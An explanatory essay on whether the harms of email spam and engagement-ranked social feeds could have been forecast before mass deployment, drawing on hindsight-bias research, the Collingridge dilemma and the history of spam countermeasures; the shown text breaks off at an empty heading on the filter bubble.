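# Could the harms of past consumer technologies have been forecast before mass deployment?

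## What would it mean to have forecast a harm?

Over the past few decades, email, recommender systems (software that chooses and orders what each user sees) and phone messaging became everyday tools for hundreds of millions of people. Each also brought harms. Email brought spam, critics blamed recommender systems for damaging public debate, and fraudsters began using text messages. One question for technology assessment, the study of what technologies do to society, is whether anyone could have forecast these harms before mass deployment, the point at which a large share of the public uses a technology every day. The question has returned with artificial intelligence because people trying to anticipate the harms of AI have few past cases to calibrate against.

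Whether these harms could have been forecast depends a good deal on what counts as a forecast. A warning is an advance statement, public or internal, that a technology may cause a particular harm. A forecast is a warning specific enough to check, because its author commits to what will happen, roughly when, and how likely or how large the harm will be.

Two statements about email show the difference. Jacob Palme (1984), in *You Have 134 Unread Mail! Do You Want To Reed Them Now?*, warned from a Stockholm computer centre that electronic mail could cause severe information overload if many people used it, because sending one message to a large number of people was so easy. Around 2000 the market research firm Jupiter Communications predicted that the average American online would receive more than 1,600 commercial emails in 2005, up from 40 in 1999, and that the volume would strain people's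 attention, according to ClickZ's *E-Mail Marketing Delivering the Message*. (The ClickZ article has no date, but E-Commerce Times' *E-Mail Marketing To Reach $7.3B by 2005* places the prediction just after the costliest email virus up to then, which fits the ILOVEYOU outbreak of May 2000.)

Palme was on to something, but did not say how many counted as "many" or by when, so no observation in any particular year could have proved the claim wrong. Jupiter's forecast can be checked because it gave numbers, and the results are mixed. HispanicAd's *Spam shrinking & e-mail marketing growing modestly* (2006) reported that JupiterResearch later counted 3,253 pieces of spam per active email consumer in 2005, so spam alone came to about twice the predicted total. Jupiter had expected spending of $7.3 billion in 2005, but the later figure was $885 million. The spending comparison is rough, since the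 later figure covers only the United States and E-Commerce Times described the earlier one as worldwide. Still, Jupiter seems to have had the direction right and the reason partly wrong. Its analysts expected businesses to pay for mail that customers had agreed to receive, but much of the mail that arrived was unsolicited.

### Four steps from unease to forecast

Between a vague worry and a number with a year attached there is a lot of room, and most old warnings fall somewhere inside it. A four-step scale sorts them:

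1. General unease. The author fears or dislikes the technology but describes no path from it to a harm. One test is to swap in another technology: if the sentence reads just as well about television, it belongs here.
2. The right mechanism. The author identifies the feature that later did the damage, without identifying the damage.
3. The right harm. The author identifies who will suffer and how.
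4. The right harm with a scale or a date. The author adds a size, a probability or a year that somebody could later compare with a measurement.

Placing a warning requires a dated copy of the author's words and separate evidence of what later happened. The title alone can mislead. Jon Postel's *On the Junk Mail Problem* (1975) was about malfunctioning computers, though its title now suggests spam. A host (a computer attached to the ARPA Network, a forerunner of the internet) could not refuse particular messages and had to read everything other hosts sent it, so a malfunctioning host could swamp it and use up its processor time. The inability to refuse messages later mattered for spam too, so Postel's warning reaches step 2, the right mechanism. Palme's warning reaches step 3 for information overload, but its placing is less clear for spam in the narrow sense, since an inbox can overflow with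 mail from colleagues.

Step 4 also needs a measurable outcome, and even current spam levels were hard to measure. Pew Research Center collected estimates of how much spam each internet user had received in 2001, and they ranged from nearly 600 messages to over 1,400. Setting a date does not help much if the outcome is vague. Bill Gates, the Microsoft founder, said in January 2004 that "two years from now, spam will be solved". CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* quoted a security executive who thought any user's inbox refuted this. Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* was less definite, because filters had by then spared many users most of the nuisance, and the verdict depended on what "solved" meant.

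The scale grades how specific a warning is, so accuracy needs a separate score. Jupiter is on step 4 even though its figure was too low by half. A low step is not always a failing. Andrews's *Better anticipating unintended consequences* distinguishes forecasting, which attaches a date to a specific future, from foresight, which sets out several plausible futures so that people can prepare for them. An engineer who lists ways a system could go wrong is doing foresight, and it would be odd to mark the engineer down for not giving a year, or to count the list as a forecast once one item on it has come true.

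### Five dates

People who say a warning came "years ahead" usually don't say which event it preceded. Lead time is the time between a warning and some later event, and four dates matter besides the date of the warning. This table uses invented years for an imaginary messaging service.

| Event | What fixes the date | Invented year |
|---|---|---|
| First real instance | The earliest documented case of the harm | 2001 |
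| Warning | The day the author published it or sent it round | 2003 |
| Mass deployment | An adoption figure, such as half of adults using the service weekly | 2006 |
| Mass harm | A measurement of the harm that passes a stated threshold | 2010 |
| Effective response | The point at which a countermeasure starts to bring the measured harm down | 2015 |

The 2003 warning came two years after the first real instance, three years before mass deployment and seven years before mass harm. A critic of the company would cite the seven years, while its lawyers would say that the author had only described something already happening. Both would be correct, so a lead time means little until somebody names the later event.

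The imaginary dates also show that whether a warning comes in time depends on the remedy. If a fix took four years to build, work begun on the day of the warning would have finished in 2007, a year too late to ship with the mass product but three years before the mass harm. If the fix took eight years, the same warning would have come too late for both. The date of an effective response is often different from the date of a new law or a company announcement, since either can leave the harm unchanged.

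A warning is also easier to make after the first real instance of a harm. Someone who has already seen one fraudulent message only has to guess that there will be more. Such a warning is still useful, and sometimes the most useful kind, but it is weaker evidence that people could have foreseen the harm from the design alone.

### Why old texts look prophetic

Anyone who searches old papers for forecasts of a harm already knows that the harm occurred, and that knowledge changes what the papers seem to contain. This is an example of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once its outcome is known. In the classic demonstration, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003), Baruch Fischhoff gave students passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events. One passage described the British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814,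 with four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. The "Before" group read only the passage. Each of the four "After" groups also read a sentence reporting one of the endings as true, so three of those groups received a false report. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the passage. The Before group gave a British victory 33.8% on average, while students told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False reports also raised estimates, from 21.3% to 38.4% for a Gurka victory and from 32.3% to 48.0% for a stalemate without a settlement. Fischhoff ran six such sub-experiments over four events, for a total of 24 comparisons. Reporting an ending raised its estimate in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and roughly doubled its odds.

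The outcome students believed also affected how they judged the evidence. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78. Those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11, and those who had not been told the outcome rated it at 4.28. This is the finding that matters most for reading old documents, because a searcher who knows that spam became a problem will pick out the one paragraph on junk mail and pass over the others, which the author may have thought more important.

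Trying to ignore the known outcome did not help much. When Fischhoff asked new students to answer as if they had not known the ending, they still rated it an average of 9.2 percentage points more likely than students who had not been told it. The difference was 8.7 points when another group had to guess what students without the ending would have said, a task close to a historian's. Memory is also unreliable. People who had estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. An inventor's recollection of having foreseen a harm is therefore weak evidence without a document from the time.

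The experiment has a mixed replication record. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the "answer as if you did not know" task with 890 people and found a medium-sized gap of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures was a preregistered study by Seda and colleagues (2025), *Hindsight Bias*. Both failed replications also tested for a link with depressive symptoms. Fifty years of other research has found the bias in many settings and shown that warning people about it does little. The direction of the effect therefore looks more reliable than Fischhoff's exact figures.

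Some of the upward revision may be learning, as Fischhoff allowed, because someone who has seen four similar wars and hears how a fifth ended has a reason to revise their estimate. But estimates rose for every ending people were told, including the false ones, which does not look like learning.

A searcher can reduce the risk of overstating past warnings by deciding what would count as a warning before opening the archive, reading whole texts, and recording every harm the author predicted, including those that never occurred. Specific warnings are also harder to inflate, since a reader can read a connection into a vague text but cannot supply a number that isn't there. Selection can still make a specific prediction look like foresight. Pew Research Center's collection included predictions that spam would double or triple in 2002, that it would triple by 2006, and that it would reach 3,800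 messages per user by 2006. With that many predictions, one was likely to be nearly right, and whoever finds it later will be tempted to call it foresight. Establishing the base rate, or how often such predictions come true in general, requires separate evidence.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Some scholars doubt that early forecasts of this kind are possible. David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is plain, he continued, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

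Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers could still have changed its design and use fairly easily, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Later everyone could see the effects, but by then other technologies had grown up around the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too. In terms of the five dates, he claims that people learn about the effects around the date of mass harm, and that control stops being easy around the date of mass deployment.

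In the same book, Collingridge proposed controlling technology without relying on prediction, by preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. Genus and Stirling list related advice in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, such as keeping several technical options alive and building systems out of many small units instead of a few very large ones. They also complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of the argument.

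In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) objects that the reply still requires some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. Flexibility costs money, and a developer has to decide how much of it to buy. Someone who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either, and so could not have chosen the right amount of flexibility. Croy argues that foresight comes in degrees. People could say far more about the effects of the electric car in 1990 than about those of the petrol car in 1908.

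The record since 1980 supports Croy on this. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that experience refutes the extreme form of the dilemma. Regulators did well where a new technology caused harm through a familiar route, such as a known pollutant from combustion. They did worse where the harm depended on how people and institutions responded. Recommender systems look like a clear case of the second kind, because their effects depend on what users click and what publishers then produce. Email is a more mixed case, since paper junk mail had already shown that advertisers would send people unsolicited messages.

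### Three questions that hindsight runs together

Asking whether a harm could have been forecast raises three questions, which call for different evidence. The first is whether anyone predicted it, which archives can settle, at least when the answer is yes. The second is whether a careful forecaster, using what people knew at the time, could have given the harm a high probability. One old warning cannot settle this, because the answer also depends on how many equally sensible warnings turned out to be wrong. The third is whether there was enough evidence to justify action.

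In *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, a paper for an American computing research body, Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024) distinguish harms that nobody foresaw from harms that nobody could have foreseen. They argue that many harms of computing were "willfully unforeseen", meaning that a proper analysis would have found them but companies and universities had little incentive to do one. The incentive problem is plausible. The claim about what a proper analysis would have found is harder to accept as it stands, because the paper gives examples such as social media without reconstructing what an analyst could have known beforehand. Fischhoff's students were overconfident in this kind of judgement.

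A precaution can be worth taking even when the harm is quite unlikely. Let *p* be the chance of the harm, *L* the loss if it happens, *e* the share of that loss the precaution would prevent, and *C* the precaution's cost. On a simple expected-cost view, the precaution is worth taking when *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a $1 billion loss, and a precaution would prevent half of it. Spending up to $25 million on the precaution would be justified, so a forecaster who thought the harm very unlikely could still be right to recommend a $10 million fix.

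The formula also shows why the kind of action matters. Andrews contrasts precaution, which uses an assessment to decide whether a technology goes ahead, with risk management, which uses it to decide the extent and conditions of use. Holding back email in 1984 would have meant giving up nearly all its benefits, and a warning without a date or a number could hardly have justified that loss. Palme was asking for a much smaller change, giving receivers more control over incoming messages.

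## Who foresaw email spam, and how early?

Palme worried about how easily one person could write to a crowd. It was also very cheap, which mattered at least as much. In 1999 Sally Hambridge and Albert Lunde compared the costs in RFC 2635, one of the memos, called Requests for Comments, in which engineers propose and record how the internet works. They wrote that a commercial mailing on paper in the United States cost the sender about $1 per addressee, while bulk email cost about a hundredth of a cent. Recipients bore most of the cost of an email, since they paid for their own connections and disk space.

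If a million letters cost $1 million to send, an advertiser with a $100 product needs 10,000 buyers, or one recipient in a hundred, to break even, ignoring the cost of making the product. If a million emails cost $100, one buyer is enough, and the advertiser has no reason to find out which of the other 999,999 recipients don't want to hear about the product. Paper marketers did have a reason. In 1996, Garfinkel explained in *Can That Spam* that they typically spent 50 cents a person and really did not want to write to people who did not want the mail.

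Some campaigns have had far lower response rates. Researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge), and followed one pharmacy campaign for 26 days. They counted almost 350 million messages and 28 sales, worth $2,731.88, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Economics of Spam*. That is one sale for every 12.5 million messages, and about 78 cents in revenue for every 100,000. At the 1999 price, sending 100,000 messages would have cost $10, so the campaign would have lost a lot of money. It made financial sense only because Storm's operators sent the mail from other people's computers and so avoided even the sender's small share of the cost.

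Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Each dollar they earned therefore cost others roughly $100. Much of the cost was wasted time, but Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, quotes the economists as saying that mail servers also needed more than five times the capacity they would have without spam.

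SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol), which mail servers use to pass messages to each other, did not correct the imbalance. The Internet Society's *The History of Spam* (2014) points out that SMTP did not require senders to give an authentic return address. A recipient who wanted to block or sue an advertiser often had no reliable way to identify them.

### Warnings from 1975 to 1992

Postel's memo of November 1975, which reached step 2 of the scale, also proposed letting hosts refuse messages from particular sources. A host would send the refusal to its IMP, the small computer that connected it to the ARPA Network (ARPANET). The network would discard further messages from that source at the receiving end or, to save traffic, at the sending end. A host could count the unwanted messages from each source and send the refusal once the count passed a threshold.

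The memo came closest to describing advertisers when it briefly mentioned sources that are "simply annoying". It did not specify how the IMPs would refuse messages, and there was probably little commercial mail to refuse at the time. In 1997 Paul Vixie applied a similar idea to spam with the Realtime Blackhole List, a shared list of spam sources whose mail a server could refuse.

The earliest documented advertisement by email was sent on 3 May 1978 by Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. He wanted to invite people on the American west coast to see the company's new machines, and took their addresses from the printed directory of ARPANET users. The mail program accepted only 320 addresses, and the rest spilled into the body of the message. Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* reproduces the message and a sample of the replies.

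The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the network, called the message a "flagrant violation" of the rule that ARPANET was for official government business, and complained to Thuerk's boss. Users disagreed about what was wrong with it. Jake Feinler, of the Network Information Center, thought advertising gave companies with access to the network an unfair advantage over those without. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, had not received the message and doubted it would have been a bother, but he changed his mind after seeing a copy and wrote that nobody should be allowed to send a message with a header that long.

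On 7 May, Mark Crispin wrote from Stanford asking the others to distinguish ARPANET from other, possibly commercial, networks, where banning junk mail on ARPANET would not solve the problem. He could imagine junk mail going to people who joined Dialnet, a project to link computers over ordinary telephone lines, with "no way it could be prevented or stopped". He guessed that the ultimate solution was the command that deletes an unwanted message.

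This is step 3, the right harm, because Crispin said who would receive the mail and why nobody could stop it. He gave no date or volume. His warning came four days after the first real instance, so he had an example to work from, but he predicted its spread to a kind of network that hardly existed yet. A reader in 1978 would still have had little reason to pick out his remark. The same exchange contains warnings about unfair competition, unfair hiring, censorship and tighter outside controls, and Crispin's thoughts on other networks take up only a few sentences at the end of a long message.

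Templeton thinks the angry reaction probably kept the problem from coming back for many years. That seems right for a small network with one owner and a rule against advertising. It also fits Crispin's point, because the reprimand could work only where somebody had the authority to issue it.

In March 1982 Peter Denning, then president of the Association for Computing Machinery, devoted a letter in its magazine to "Electronic Junk". He argued that researchers had concentrated on producing and distributing information and should now work on controlling what reaches the people who have to use it. Bendersky, Metzler and colleagues (2024), in *Searching Personal Collections*, credit Denning with anticipating the rise of junk email and asking researchers to build filters against it. That puts the letter on step 3, although Denning, like Palme two years later, seems to have worried about overload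 in general and not only about advertisers.

The magazine's June issue printed criticisms of the letter and Denning's replies. In the notes to a later magazine column, *Email*, the columnist refers to Denning's "prescience". The columnist was writing in 1996 or later, when spam was already common, so hindsight may have influenced that judgement. Denning's request for filters is harder to attribute to hindsight, because filters eventually kept email usable.

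In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) warned that the ease and low cost of sending the same message to many people "all but invite abuse". One of them had returned from a short vacation to find 241 messages. They expected neither a law nor a fee to work well, because a law would have trouble defining the offence and a fee high enough to deter advertisers would also apply to notes between friends.

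Their alternative was to make sending a message take computing time. The sender's computer would have to solve a moderately hard problem for each message and recipient, and the recipient's mail program would discard any message without a correct answer. One candidate was finding a square root modulo a large prime number *p*. Given *x*, the sender must find a number *y* whose square leaves the remainder *x* when divided by *p*. For a 1,024-bit prime, the known methods need at least about a thousand multiplications to find *y*, while checking it takes only one. The problem would depend on the text, the time and the recipient, so a sender could not reuse an answer.

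Dwork and Naor suggested setting the difficulty so that solving took, say, 10 seconds and checking took a hundredth of a second. Someone writing to a friend would barely notice, but a bulk mailer's computer could send only 8,640 messages a day. Legitimate bulk senders, such as conference organisers, could pay an authority that held a mathematical shortcut. Users could also accept mail from regular correspondents without any calculation.

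The paper is also on step 3, and it explains the mechanism more clearly than the other early warnings. Neither Postel nor Crispin nor Dwork and Naor predicted how much spam there would be or in what year. Step 4 forecasts such as Jupiter's appeared around 2000, when spam was already a daily nuisance and market researchers had customers for the numbers.

The early writers also largely failed to foresee the criminal industry that later sent much of the spam, though they foresaw unwanted advertising well. Postel pictured a broken machine, and Crispin was reacting to a well-known company that had signed its name. Dwork and Naor's example of a bulk mailer was the department store Macy's announcing a sale, and in their scheme all users agreed to obey the pricing authority. They did consider cheats, but reasoned that anyone who cheated on a large scale would attract suspicion. None of these writers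 described a sender who forged addresses, took over strangers' computers or tried to rob the recipient.

### From one law firm to most of the world's mail

Spam became common on Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion groups, before it did in email. In January 1994 somebody posted a religious message headed "Global Alert for All: Jesus is Coming Soon" to every group. In April the law firm of Canter and Siegel posted an advertisement for its immigration services, headed with a reference to the "Green Card Lottery", to more than 6,000 groups. Ferrara (2019) reports in *The History of Digital Spam* that the firm went out of business and Canter was disbarred. These consequences were much harsher than the reprimand Thuerk received in 1978, but they did not deter further spam as his reprimand had.

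By then nobody owned the network as the Defense Communications Agency had owned ARPANET, which closed in 1990, so advertisers no longer needed anyone's permission to use it. *SPAM* (2011), a review of the technology and the law, links a large rise in internet use to the US Congress's decision to open up electronic commerce in 1995.

Bulk mailers then began sending their messages through other people's servers. Many mail servers were open relays, which forwarded mail for anybody, a courtesy from the days when the people running them trusted each other. A spammer could give a university's server one copy of a message and a long list of addresses, and the server would send the message to all of them. The Internet Society's timeline dates the first hijacking of a relay to 1997.

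In *‘Spam’ mail bothersome, but difficult to regulate*, Doyle (1998) reported that junk mail was slowing the University of Michigan's email service. Kari Gluski, who worked on the university's systems, said email was "very vulnerable" because it was a cooperative model with no authentication. The staff reduced the mail that outsiders were sending through the university to other outsiders, but stopping junk mail addressed to the university's own users was harder.

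When administrators closed their relays, spammers moved to botnets, the first of which appeared in 2003. The security company IronPort found in June 2006 that 80% of spam came from hijacked computers. A few spammers controlled much of the business. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) mentions that when one big spammer went offline in 2009, global email traffic fell by a third.

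According to the Internet Society, spam first outnumbered legitimate email in May 2003, 25 years after Thuerk's message. Email had already reached mass deployment by then. Pew's surveys found that about half of American adults were online in 2000, most of them using email. *Stopping Spam* (Goodman, Heckerman and Rounthwaite, 2005) put spam at more than two thirds of all email, and the security company Symantec put it at 88% in 2010. These figures come from different companies measuring different customers' email, so they show the direction of the trend better than its exact path.

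### Who resisted the remedies

Filtering was technically possible years before most people would accept it. In 1998, Andrew Inman of the University of Michigan's technology division said that filtering users' mail would go against its policy of openness and create an enormous amount of work. Filtering by content requires scanning each message, and Inman thought that most people did not want even a computer program opening their mail. Vulis (1996), in a post to a mailing list about cryptography and privacy, reported that some users of AOL, then a large internet provider, also disliked the idea of AOL deciding what they could read.

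These objections were reasonable, and filters did lose legitimate mail. But the growing volume of spam and better filters made filtering more worthwhile. Early filters looked for forbidden words, which spammers could easily avoid. In 1998, *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, by Heckerman, Horvitz and colleagues, described software that learned from examples of good and bad mail how strongly each feature indicated junk. Bendersky and colleagues list some of the features, including the phrase "Free money", heavy use of exclamation marks and the sender's domain (the part of an address after the @ sign).

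To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose that half of all mail is spam, that "free money" appears in one spam message in 50 and one good message in 5,000, and that a row of exclamation marks appears in 20% of spam and 2% of good mail. The phrase is 100 times as common in spam, and the punctuation 10 times as common. The method treats the two clues as independent and multiplies the ratios, so a message with both has 1,000 to 1 odds of being spam, a probability of about 99.9%.

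The software then needs a rule for acting on that probability. Losing a job offer is much worse than deleting one more advertisement by hand, so Heckerman and colleagues weighted the two kinds of mistake differently. If losing a good message is 100 times as bad as letting through a junk one, the filter should remove a message only when the probability of spam is above about 99%.

Filters also met resistance inside the companies that built them. In *Heckerthoughts* (2023), David Heckerman recalls proposing a learned filter at Microsoft because he was exasperated by his own junk mail. Each user would be able to keep a junk folder from which the filter would continue to learn, but senior managers decided that this was too much trouble for users. Heckerman still spends at least an hour a month going through his junk mail because his one-size-fits-all filter catches so many good messages. Microsoft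 also got into a dispute over the filtering of electronic greeting cards from Blue Mountain Arts, a company it had tried and failed to buy before starting its own card service.

Plans to make senders pay had many supporters but never became a standard. Campus Technology's *Pay Per Send* (February 2004) described electronic stamps from a company called Goodmail. An internet provider would pass on mail with a valid stamp, discard mail without one and keep most of the revenue. The article said that Yahoo and other large providers were looking carefully at such systems. The difficulty was that stamps protected only people willing to discard unstamped mail, which was nearly all mail while few senders bought stamps.

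In January 2004, Bill Gates said that spam would be solved within two years. His main hope was also to make senders do some work or pay. He spoke of puzzles for the sender's computer to solve, much like Dwork and Naor's, and of a small payment that recipients could claim for mail they did not want. Dwork and Naor had by then revived their proposal. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, which they wrote with Goldberg, said that 10 seconds of computing per message would radically alter the economics of spam.

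Botnets weaken that claim considerably. At 10 seconds of computing per message, the 350 million messages in the Storm study would have needed about 1,560 computers running nonstop for 26 days, and a botnet's owner does not pay for the computers. Rustock, the largest botnet on record when companies and governments took it down in 2011, had infected over a million machines and could send 30 billion messages a day. With the puzzle, a million machines could still send 8.6 billion a day. That would have cut Rustock's capacity by about 70%, which would have helped but not solved the problem. Cash payments have a worse problem, because the bill would go to the owner of the hijacked computer.

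Gates had a reasonable theory of why spam paid, but his prediction was still wrong by a wide margin. His deadline for ending spam passed in January 2006, while spam was rising from two thirds of all mail to 88%. He and his researchers knew more about spam than almost anybody writing in 1978 or 1982, so forecasting the cure seems to have been harder than forecasting the harm. Noticing that email was cheap to send was enough to forecast the harm, but forecasting the cure also required guessing how spammers would respond to it.

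Legislation did less than its supporters hoped. In a statement that Information Today reprinted in 2002, the Coalition Against Unsolicited Commercial E-Mail, a volunteer group that wanted legislation, argued that spammers steal recipients' time and providers' bandwidth. In 2003 the US Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which banned false sender information and misleading subject lines and required every commercial message to offer a way to opt out. It did not require prior consent, so a company could lawfully email strangers until each one objected. It also overrode many state laws, some of which were stricter.

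Opting out had a known weakness. Paul Killey, who ran the engineering college's computer network at Michigan, had advised people in 1998 never to ask an unknown sender to take them off a list, because a reply proved the address was live. The Federal Trade Commission raised a similar objection in June 2004, when it advised Congress against a national do-not-email registry. It said spammers could use the registry as a list of valid addresses if there was no way to authenticate senders.

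Dwork and Naor's doubts about legislation held up well. *SPAM* reports that people never agreed on a definition of spam, and that some counted only fraudulent commercial mail. Ferrara adds that spammers can move to countries with looser rules, though he thinks regulation has helped when combined with technical measures. Spam's share of email kept rising for years after the Act, so the Act's date is a poor choice for the date of an effective response.

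### Authentication, and spam in 2025

Engineers eventually added part of the identity check that SMTP had left out. With Sender Policy Framework, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail, the sending server attaches a digital signature, and the receiving server checks it against a key that the domain's owner has published. These methods became internet specifications in 2006 and 2007, respectively, about a decade after the first relay hijackings. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use both.

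The lack of such checks had mattered for fraud as well as advertising. Ferrara describes a 2006 study at Indiana University in which 16% of recipients gave up their login details in response to a fake message from an unknown sender at the university, compared with 72% when the message seemed to come from a friend.

Filters have made the biggest difference to ordinary users. Ferrara describes the large providers' systems as close to perfect in accuracy, and reports that the network equipment maker Cisco advertises a detection rate above 99.9%. Garfinkel warned in 1996 that junk mail could make email the internet's last "killer app" as well as its first. That did not happen, even when nearly nine messages in ten were spam, because filters kept most spam out of inboxes. Mail providers still have to receive and sort all of it, so part of the burden is now hidden from users.

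Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* put spam at 44.99% of the world's email that year, down 2.28 percentage points from 2024. The share rose again late in the year, to 52.87% in November. Kaspersky also blocked more than 144 million malicious attachments, 15% more than in 2024 (Kaspersky, 2026), and 554 million attempts to follow fraudulent links.

Authentication shows who handled a message but not whether it is fraudulent, and spammers exploit this. Kaspersky describes one method in which a fraudster creates a survey in Google Forms, writes the scam into its description and completes the survey using the victim's email address. Google then automatically sends the victim a notification from its own servers, which most spam filters treat as authentic.

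## Did the predictions about recommender systems and public debate come true?

The software behind a social media feed estimates how likely a user is to react to each post and puts the posts most likely to get a reaction at the top. Critics blame this practice, called engagement ranking, for dividing the public. Some writers warned of that kind of division more than a decade before any large social network ranked its posts.

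### How engagement ranking works

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why companies rank posts by engagement in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Companies want users to be happy, come back and see advertisements, but they have no good way to measure how a single post affects any of that. They can tell almost immediately whether a user clicked, liked or commented.

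The calculation has two steps. A machine-learning model, trained on what users did with earlier posts, predicts the probability (*P*) that this user will take each possible action on this post. The platform then multiplies each probability by a weight (*w*) that its engineers have chosen, and adds up the results:

score = (*w*₁ × *P*₁) + (*w*₂ × *P*₂) + (*w*₃ × *P*₃) + …

Twitter published the weights in its recommendation algorithm in 2023, a first for a major platform according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reported that a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply 27 times as much as a retweet. The table applies those weights to two posts, using invented probabilities for one user.

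| Action | Weight | Report on the city budget | Insult aimed at the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 3% |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Reply | 27 | 0.5% | 3% |
| **Score** | | **0.205** | **0.835** |

The user is three times as likely to like the budget report as the insult and twice as likely to share it, but the insult scores four times as high because it provokes replies, and an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one.

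Twitter's formula also gave a heavy weight to negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested in this tweet". If that weight were −50 and only the insult risked such a click, a 1% chance of one would cut the insult's score to 0.335, still ahead of the report. The insult would fall behind once the chance passed about 1.3%. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on the weights, which platforms change often. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about newer code from X (formerly Twitter), a reply has ten times the weight of a like, partly because replies are rare and would otherwise hardly affect the score. If the retweet weight stayed at 1, the insult would score 0.175, less than twice the report's 0.095. X still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, so the method itself has not changed.

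The argument about algorithmically ranked feeds began before the feeds existed. Amazon was recommending products in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social networks adopted the technique later. Facebook introduced its algorithm for ordering posts in 2009, according to the World Economic Forum's *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old* (2016). The early version, EdgeRank, multiplied a score for how close the user was to the poster by a weight for the type of post, and lowered the result as the post aged. Engineers set all of this by hand until about the start of 2011, when Facebook switched to machine learning, according to MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*. Twitter began ranking its feed in 2016.

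### Cyberbalkans, 1996

Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson, two researchers at MIT, presented the earliest of the well-known warnings in December 1996. *Electronic Communities*, the version they released in 1997, models people who have limited attention and can keep up only a fixed number of contacts. When distance no longer limits whom they can talk to, they can choose contacts by shared interest rather than by location, and groups with different interests may lose touch with each other. The researchers called this "cyberbalkanization".

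They also proposed ways to measure it. For one index, they squared the number of members each pair of interest groups had in common and divided by the product of the two groups' sizes. They then subtracted the average over all pairs from 1. Two groups of 100 people with 50 members in common score 0.75, and groups with no common members score 1.

In their example, twelve people with three different interests start in mixed neighbourhoods, and the index is 0.35. It rises to 1 when everyone can reach everyone else and wants contact only with people who share their interest. Weaker preferences also raise it. Among people with two contacts each, the index is 0.49 if they don't care whom they talk to, and 0.84 if they reserve one contact for someone who shares their interest.

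The result holds only if people's tastes are narrower than the mix of people around them. Among people who like variety, the same technology brings groups together. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson wrote that "no single scenario is inevitable" and gave no probability for either outcome.

Their predictions went beyond the model. They described a feedback loop in which a wine lover ends up interested only in fine burgundies, and they expected the internet to help scattered members of militias find each other and "stoke each others' passions". They also noted that software might filter on people's behalf, with or without their knowledge. They already knew of one recommender system, since a footnote mentions Firefly, a website that recommended music by comparing users with similar tastes.

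### The Daily Me, 2001

Cass Sunstein, a law professor then at the University of Chicago, brought the worry to a wider public with *Republic.com* (2001) and repeated the argument that August in an essay, *Democracy and the Internet*. He argued that a democracy needs citizens to come across topics and opinions they did not choose, and to share some experiences. Newspapers and broadcasters had provided both. People who read only a "Daily Me", a news package they had chosen entirely in advance, would get neither.

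The second half of Sunstein's argument came from social psychology. Like-minded people who discuss an issue tend to adopt a more extreme version of their original view, because they hear mostly arguments for one side and want the group to think well of them. In one experiment, French citizens became more critical of the United States after discussing it. Sunstein expected the same online and thought it was already happening among hate groups and militias. He also warned of cascades, in which people adopt a false belief because others seem to hold it. His example was the South African president Thabo Mbeki, who found websites denying that HIV causes AIDS and repeated their doubts in public.

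Most of the filters Sunstein described were menus, such as Zatso.com, which let users tick the kinds of news story they wanted. One exception was TiVo, a television recorder that learned its owner's tastes and suggested programmes. Ranked social feeds did not exist yet, but the difference between them and menus matters because someone choosing from a menu knows what they have filtered out.

It is unclear how firmly Sunstein was predicting harm. In the 2001 essay he wrote that unlimited choice was "likely to produce serious problems for individuals and society at large" and that these would follow by "a kind of iron logic". Roll Call's *Author Refines, Revises 'Republic.com'* (2007) quotes the second edition as saying that the real goal was not "to make a prediction about its uses". By then, critics had argued that perfect filtering was unlikely and that the results of experiments on small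 groups did not carry over to the internet. If Sunstein was only describing a risk, the evidence can't refute him, but he can't be credited with a successful forecast either.

### The filter bubble, 2011

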